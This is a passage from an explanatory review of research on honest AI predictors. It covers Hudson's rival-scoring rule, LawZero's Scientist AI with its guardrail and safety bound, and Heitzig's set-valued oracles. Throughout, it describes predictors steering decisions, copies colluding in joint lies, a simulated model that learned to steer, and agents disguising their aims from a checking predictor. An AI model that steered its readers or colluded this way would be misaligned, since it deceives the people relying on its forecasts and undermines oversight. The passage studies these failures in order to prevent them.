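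In the two-project example, this score averages zero for both honest reports and the lie, because the forecast for the funded project is accurate in both cases. The forecaster therefore neither gains nor loses by lying about A. Some randomness in the funder's choice would break the tie. If the funder chose the lower-ranked project a tenth of the time, reporting 0.05 for A would worsen the forecaster's score by about 0.02 on average. Unlike Chen and colleagues' rule, this one doesn't require the funder to know the exact probabilities, but it does require at least two results for every action she takes.

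### Scoring each predictor against a rival

Hudson escapes the impossibility result by adding a second predictor. Both give forecasts for every action, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's on the action taken. With n predictors, the score of predictor i is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, outcome) − average of s(pⱼ, outcome) over the other predictors j,

where s is an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper rule and pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for that action. The scores always add up to zero. Steering the funder from A to B lowers both predictors' Brier penalties from 0.25 to 0.09, so the difference between them doesn't change.

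The funder also needs a way to choose when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main result, she uses the more favourable forecast for each action. If both predictors honestly report 0.1 for B, the possibilities are as follows:

| First predictor on A | Second predictor on A | Project funded | First predictor's score | Second predictor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | A | −0.2025 | +0.2025 |
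| 0.5 | 0.05 | A | +0.2025 | −0.2025 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | B | 0 | 0 |

A predictor who lies alone does not change the decision and loses to its rival. If both lie, the funder picks B and neither predictor loses, but either could then gain 0.2025 by switching to the truth. Joint lying is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium neither predictor could do better by changing only its own report.

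Exaggeration doesn't last either. If both predictors claim that B has a 0.9 chance, the funder picks B. Since she goes by the higher number, one of them can then report 0.1 without changing her decision and beat its rival's score by 0.64.

Hudson proves that with two or more predictors who all know the true probabilities, the funder gets the best action in every equilibrium. The funder can also average the forecasts if there are only two predictors and she has ordinary expected-value preferences. Averaging many forecasts is riskier. If nineteen out of twenty predictors report 0 for A and 0.1 for B, the twentieth can raise A's average only to 0.05 and lower B's only to 0.095, so the funder would still choose B even if A were better. One remedy is to pick a predictor at random and follow its forecasts.

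Another theorem shows that among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve the result. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create an incentive for honesty by accident.

The competition gives predictors less incentive to be accurate about actions that the funder doesn't take. Both predictors could report 0.3 for B, and she would still fund A without finding out whether they were right about B. This matters if developers want to use the forecasts as training data, for example to teach another model which proposals are good. Choosing at random solves this, and the funder gives up less than she would with a single predictor, because she needs to randomize only among actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth. The intensive care unit could choose randomly between two promising treatments and never withhold care.

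### Training a predictor against its own copy

Hudson tested joint scoring in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers describing each situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose the actions whose forecasts it preferred. Ordinary training wouldn't have rewarded steering in this setup, so Hudson let the gradient pass through the decision-maker's choice.

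Without any remedy, the model learned to steer the decision-maker's choices. Its forecasts became most accurate for whichever action the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and from about that point the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because, once the forecast for an action was inaccurate, training pushed the model to keep the decision-maker away from that action and discouraged corrections that would have made the action more attractive.

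The remedy had two versions. One scored the model against a frozen copy of itself. Because their forecasts were identical, the model's score was always zero and it couldn't gain from a change of action, but a small improvement in its forecast would still put it ahead of the copy. The other version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. With either version, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept rising, and both measures ended significantly higher than without the remedy.

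A second experiment began with a model that had already learned to steer. Training against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the gradient through the decision-maker, which Hudson compares to training on historical data. The dropout version removed the steering faster and left the forecasts more accurate, but its advantage was statistically significant only over removing the gradient, not over using the exact copy. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because the predictor with the more accurate forecast then gains from having its action chosen. The results held with Brier scores, with averaged forecasts, with more than two predictors and after pretraining on historical data.

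The simulation confirms that the rule can remove a steering incentive that training would otherwise exploit. It provides much weaker evidence about a large model that can reason about its readers, because this network only followed a gradient the experimenter had given it.

### Where the guarantees can fail

All these designs depend on which actions are listed. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about their dishes. A predictor could report that he won't enjoy a certain restaurant, and if he went anyway, he might order something cheap, which may be easier to predict. Listing every dish would fix this but make the list very long. The diner can instead repeatedly split the options in half and ask which half would turn out better, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand dishes.

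Other kinds of influence are harder to list. If project A's staff read the forecast and lose heart, the forecast affects their chance of success even after the funder has chosen A. The bank run is harder still, because the responses are thousands of separate decisions to withdraw money. A forecast conditional on most depositors withdrawing would just be a forecast of a run given that there is one. Conditional forecasts suit a finance minister choosing among a few policies much better than a newspaper addressing the public.

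The reason for an action can also distort a conditional forecast. Suppose the funder usually funds B only after hearing privately that it has made a breakthrough, and B then succeeds 80 percent of the time. The forecast "If you fund B, it will succeed with probability 0.8" would be accurate for her past choices. But if she now funded B because of that forecast, without any private news, its chance of success would still be 0.1. Boeken and colleagues rule this out by assuming that nothing influences both the action and the outcome.

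Hudson's theorems assume that the predictors share the same information. Without that assumption, a predictor can gain by steering the funder towards the subject its rival understands least. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the first predictor knows the true chances but the second mistakenly believes that A has a 0.4 chance and B a 0.45 chance. If the first is honest, the funder picks A and the first outscores the second by only 0.01. If the first reports 0.05 for A, the funder relies on the remaining forecasts of 0.4 for A and 0.45 for B and picks B, where the first wins by 0.1225. Hudson considers this less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model, and no dishonesty appeared in the dropout experiments. Extending the theory to predictors with different information remains an open problem.

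Using copies of one model makes collusion a bigger concern. Each copy can gain by exposing a joint lie only if it thinks it can answer differently from the other. If both assume they will always answer alike, they expect to score zero whether they both lie or both tell the truth, so they have no incentive to prefer either. A slight preference for B could then determine whether they lie. However, Hudson shows that when the funder averages many forecasts, smaller coalitions of predictors can correct a lie that no single honest predictor could.

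Even if training removes steering, the model may behave differently in use. Hudson's simulated decision-maker always followed the same rule, but real readers vary and may consult only one predictor. Developers could also bring back the incentive to steer when they choose which models to keep. If a company tried several jointly trained pairs in different departments and kept the one with the lowest average Brier penalty, a pair whose members both report 0.05 for A would beat an honest pair, because its penalty would be 0.09 and the honest pair's would be 0.25.

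## Training a predictor without feedback from its effects

LawZero's design, the Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero wants to prevent the effects of the predictor's answers from influencing its training in any way, including through developers choosing the version that has predicted best in use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how developers should train the predictor and argues that it would be very unlikely to acquire goals of its own. The paper calls it "disinterested" because its training does not depend on what its predictions bring about. People would still act on its answers, and it would still predict what they do.

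### Separating facts from claims

Language models learn from text that people wrote to persuade, please or get what they wanted. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model trained to imitate this text also picks up the aims behind it, and that rewarding the model for answers people like makes the problem worse.

Their remedy starts with the training data. Software would record direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts, and almost everything else as something somebody said, with the speaker, place and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset would record only that the society stated this in 2025, which is true. The claim that the Earth accelerates upward is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence.

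A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. If a doctor wrote that a drug works, the Explainer must propose "the drug works" as one possible reason, and the predictor must give that statement a probability. The same statement would also explain trial reports, prescriptions and patients' stories that come from people who have never met. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour such shared explanations, so that the predictor learns about drugs as well as what people say about them. They treat this as an assumption for experiments to check.

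LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives as part of its motivation Anthropic's finding that models reproduce bad behaviour they have read about. OpenAI's mixed results on the same question suggest that the effect may be weaker than it first appeared. Separating what is true from what people would say would be useful anyway, because a user could ask whether a drug works without getting an imitation of a doctor's answer.

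### A fixed dataset and a single target

Before training starts, the designers choose a prior, P₀, which assigns a probability to each possible causal model of the world and favours simpler ones. They also fix a dataset Dₙ of n records. Together these determine the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

which is the probability of statement y given x and all the records. Training adjusts the predictor Q to reduce an objective that equals zero only if Q(y | x) = Pₙ(y | x) for every question.

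Suppose a series of bank runs was caused by either bad accounts or alarming forecasts, and the prior gives the two explanations equal odds. If the records are four times as probable under the forecast explanation, its posterior probability is 0.8. The calculation doesn't take into account what will happen when somebody publishes that number.

Consequence-invariant training extends this indifference from the target to the training process. No part of the process, including the choice among checkpoints, may reward or select a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers. For example, a newspaper may add this season's bank runs to next season's dataset as evidence about banks and their depositors, but it may not use scores on those runs to choose which version of the predictor to keep.

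Training on a fixed dataset does not by itself ensure that a predictor ignores the consequences of its answers because, as Hudson, Jermyn and Treutlein point out, policies that consider those consequences can fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues' objective has a single minimum, the exact posterior, which also determines the answers to questions about the future. A predictor that answered honestly about the past but strategically about the future would therefore not reach it. But the exact posterior takes far too much computation to calculate, so nobody can check an answer about the future against it. How closely a trained predictor matches the posterior on such questions will depend on approximations that developers have yet to work out.

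Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, by swapping possible futures. In their example, a marker moves along a number line, and its chance of stepping right equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could drive the marker to +10 by announcing 3/4 when the marker is to the left of +10 and 1/4 when it is to the right. Swapping left and right throughout the future turns this predictor into one that drives the marker to −10. Consequence-invariant training must treat the two predictors exactly alike.

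Training that starts out symmetric is as likely to produce a dangerous predictor as its mirror image, but both could be common. A predictor that holds the marker near 0 is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry gives no protection against it. They therefore also need an argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

### Treating the answer as an intervention

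Counterfactual oracles avoid self-reference by predicting a world in which nobody reads the answer. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to describe the world in which people do read it, so they train it on questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

which asks how likely y is if the system gives the answer q.

The "do" separates an answer's effects from what the answer reveals. Someone who sees a well-informed newspaper print a 90 percent risk of a run may infer that the bank's accounts are bad. If an editor arbitrarily sets the number to 90 percent, the accounts don't change, and only the readers' reaction can change the risk. The intervention can therefore alter the predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past. Training also blocks any signal from flowing back through the announced answer, as do the stop-gradients that Treutlein and Hudson studied.

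For the bank whose risk of a run is 0.3 + 0.5q, a perfect predictor would return 0.35 for an announcement of 0.1, 0.6 for 0.6 and 0.75 for 0.9. Each of these questions has one right answer, so the predictor has nothing to choose. The published answer should then satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

which is the fixed-point condition with the predictor's estimate in place of the true response. Here only 0.6 satisfies it.

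Each real forecast is published only once, so the data never show what a different number would have done. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues describe answering such hypothetical questions accurately as an open problem. A predictor that misestimated how strongly readers respond would select the wrong number.

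### Where choice returns

In the Scientist AI, the scaffold, which is the ordinary program code around the predictor, selects the answer to publish. When several answers satisfy the consistency condition, the scaffold picks one using written criteria that people can audit. When none does, as with the student who gets extra help only if the forecast is below 0.5, it can publish the answer that comes closest to satisfying it.

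The permitted criteria include the predictor's own estimates of harm. If 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct forecasts of a bank run, the scaffold may choose 0.1 because it leads to the safest outcome. That forecast would be both accurate and a deliberate attempt to prevent a run. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested making this choice without regard to consequences. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to aim at an outcome as long as the aim is written where people can inspect it.

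The scaffold can also use the predictor as a guardrail and withhold an answer. Designers first specify a harmful event H. The predictor then estimates the probability of H twice, once assuming the system releases the answer and once assuming it releases nothing. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, defined as log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, by at least a threshold α.

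LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent, but it also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction".

In the bank example, let H be a run, and suppose its risk is 0.4 if the newspaper prints nothing. A forecast that makes the risk 0.1 lowers the log-odds by 1.79. One that makes it 0.6 raises them by 0.81, and one that makes it 0.9 raises them by 2.60. With α set at 0.5, the newspaper could publish only the first. If 0.6 were the only correct forecast, it would publish nothing, and depositors who wanted to know the risk would learn nothing. Whoever defined H and set α, not the predictor, has already made this trade-off between informing depositors and protecting the bank.

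Bengio and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where withholding an answer is the cautious option. Withholding a forecast may not be cautious for a newspaper that normally publishes one for every bank, since readers may take a missing forecast as a bad sign.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Real training will stop before the predictor matches the posterior, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. They use the posterior to measure this increase. To be dangerous, a predictor would typically have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way, so that the guardrail kept letting its answers through.

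The argument sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let R_shell be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. Let C_bad be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within any band. The theorem is

chance of a dangerous predictor at any training step ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common within a band, then the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a million. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, the product of those two limits. The overall chance is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed that product either. The bound holds even if training moves predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones.

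The argument then depends on two numbers that, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can compute directly in practice. They argue that C_bad is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could favour them only by accident, if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as coherence.

They explain why R_shell should be small by imagining the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

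But errors often have a common cause. For example, the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested shared a bias against expressions of doubt. If one bias, such as trusting any message with a caring tone, caused all 10,000 errors, the share of dangerous predictors could be close to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues say that their figures are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. So R_shell could be anywhere between these two extremes, and the theorem is reassuring only if R_shell is near the lower one.

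### What is proved, assumed and left out

Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant, and that the bound holds if C_bad exists. They also prove that confident errors become rare if the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, but they assume that it converges. They argue, but do not prove, that C_bad and R_shell are small and that the predictor will understand factual statements as its users do. The paper only lists requirements for the software that would separate facts from claims.

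They also assume that the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail over a long series of answers. Suppose α is 0.1 and each of 50 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09. Every answer passes, but if the effects add up, the total increase is 4.5, which takes a 0.1 percent risk to about 8 percent. Designers would need to set a limit for the whole series as well as for each answer.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The result covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, or mistakes due to too little data or computing power. It also would not have ruled out the hospital model that led to 20 deaths while its scores improved, because that model had no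 goals.

The theorem also does not cover several predictors whose answers affect one another. Each would treat its own answer as an intervention but would have to predict the others' answers as part of the world. Their combined answers can be harmful even if each predictor would be safe alone.

### Objections and the evidence so far

An older dispute about predictors bears on R_shell. In a discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one reader objected that its examples assume an agent already trapped in a box, whereas developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. If so, dangerous predictors could be very rare among random networks but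 common among accurate ones. R_shell would then be large, since it is the largest share in any band.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden goal would either appear in the Explainer's stated reasons or cause a pattern of errors that raises the loss. They concede that a model might have beliefs it can't put into words, which the Explainer would miss. How much the errors raise the loss depends on what the training questions cover. A predictor that is off by 0.3 on every question about harm adds only 0.00000009 to its average squared error if those are one question in a million, but 0.0045 if they are one in twenty. The design therefore requires training to give substantial weight to safety questions.

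One critic of LawZero's earlier proposal suggested that a predictor could send itself messages by changing the world in ways that later appear in its training data. Bengio and colleagues reply that no training run rewards a predictor for influencing future data. That removes the incentive, but self-fulfilling predictions can still spread through repeated retraining, as when a slightly more reliable story gradually displaces another. The new design should reduce this drift, because a predictor that learns how readers reacted to earlier forecasts doesn't have to treat the outcomes as what would have happened without forecasts.

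The rule against selecting on live results must also apply to customers and developers. A developer who abandons a design after a year of embarrassing results is selecting predictors based on outcomes those predictors helped produce, even if every training run followed the rule.

The same critic doubted that a predictor could protect people from an agent more intelligent than itself, since the agent might disguise the purpose of its actions. LawZero wants to use the Scientist AI to check other AI systems, but the theorem by Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover a predictor facing a more intelligent agent. They argue that the scaffold can improve the predictor's answers by searching databases or running programs, as long as the predictor never trains on the effects of its own choices.

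They report no experiments but propose a way to refute their argument. Researchers could train many networks from random starting points and search for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would show that R_shell is large, but finding none would prove little because the search might have missed them. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's main components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development.

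### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes that an oracle report a set of probabilities. This is meant to keep the oracle from choosing which answer to give, though its answer can still have an influence.

Requiring only that the outcome fall somewhere in the set is too weak. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 meets that requirement for any question but gives the reader no information. At the other extreme, {0.1} and {0.9} both meet it for Heitzig's startup, so the oracle would again have to choose between them.

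Heitzig therefore imposes a stricter condition. A reader who receives a set might narrow it down and act on only part of it. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after people act on the set C, and let f(∅) be its probability if the oracle gives no answer. A set is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result from acting on some part of it:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

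For example, the student with no correct forecast has a 0.7 chance of graduating after any forecast below 0.5 and a 0.4 chance otherwise. Suppose the school gives no help if it hears no forecast, and acts on the average if it hears two. The student's chance is then 0.4 if the school hears nothing, 0.7 if it acts on 0.4, and 0.4 if it acts on 0.7 or on both numbers, whose average is 0.55. Acting on none, one or both of the numbers in the set {0.4, 0.7} therefore produces exactly the chances in that set, although no single forecast produces a chance equal to itself.

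The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set always exists. Let F(C) be the set of all outcomes that can follow from acting on parts of C. Enlarging C keeps all its existing parts, so it never removes anything from F(C). By the theorem, any rule with this property has a least fixed point, a set that satisfies F(C) = C and lies inside every other set that does. Unlike Simon's argument for single forecasts, this one doesn't require a continuous response. The least set contains f(∅), so it can't be empty.

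The oracle can look for the least set by starting with nothing and repeatedly adding outcomes. In the startup example, the chance of success is 0.40 if the oracle stays silent. Heitzig assumes that investors who hear a range react to its midpoint, and that a wide range pulls the outcome back towards 0.40. The first steps are:

| Set so far | Set after adding the possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.40 |
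| 0.40 | 0.40, 0.31 |
| 0.40, 0.31 | 0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 |

If investors act on "0.31 or 0.40", the result is 0.27. The process eventually fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and leaves scattered points between there and 0.40. It never reaches the optimistic fixed points at 0.8 and 0.9 because it starts below 0.8, which is unstable, and people's reactions push it down.

Heitzig gets a simpler range by allowing only unbroken intervals. It runs from the no-answer baseline to the equilibrium that people would reach from there. This result requires that the response never fall as the forecast rises, and that the reaction to a range stay within the reactions to the individual numbers in it. The startup example breaks the second condition because wide ranges have an effect of their own, but its least interval is still 0.10 to 0.40.

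An even-handed version starts with the baseline and every self-consistent single number, then finds the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains them all. For the startup, this set is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. It includes the futures in which the company does well, but it is so wide that the founder learns little from it.

Heitzig proposes the least set as a criterion for the Scientist AI's scaffold, but notes that it doesn't quite fit, because the scaffold publishes a single answer. A set might suit the guardrail better. The scaffold could release the answer if even the highest estimate of harm were within the acceptable limit, and pass the decision to a person if some estimates were above the limit and others below it.

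### Who chooses the rule?

Under Heitzig's formula, the founder has good reason to care which rule the oracle follows:

| What the oracle reports | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| The least set, between 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.22 |
| The even-handed set, 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 alone | 0.90 |

The oracle has no discretion under either rule, but whoever chooses the least set over the even-handed one nearly halves her chance of success. Heitzig calls this choice "a real modelling decision" and leaves open which rule is better.

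The baseline can matter even more. If the chance of success without an answer were 0.79, the least interval would run from 0.10 to 0.79. If it were 0.81, the interval would run from 0.81 to 0.90. An error of two percentage points in estimating this chance could therefore turn a warning into an endorsement. The meaning of "without an answer" is also unclear, because investors who know that the oracle refused to answer may react differently from investors who never knew that anyone had asked.

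Fixing the rule before any questions arrive prevents an oracle, or its owner, from choosing a different rule for each company. Heitzig's rule also treats success and failure symmetrically, so it needs no list of harms, but its designer can still foresee how it will tend to work. The least interval stays with the equilibrium that the status quo leads to, which suits a sound bank better than a startup that needs investors to believe in it. Bengio and colleagues' scaffold could favour the startup if its designers counted business failure as a harm, but then they would be deciding which companies deserve a hopeful forecast.

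In both designs, the people who write the rule make these decisions, and those affected by the forecasts may have no part in them. An audit can check whether the scaffold followed its criteria, but the founder would object to the criteria themselves, and neither proposal gives her a way to do that.
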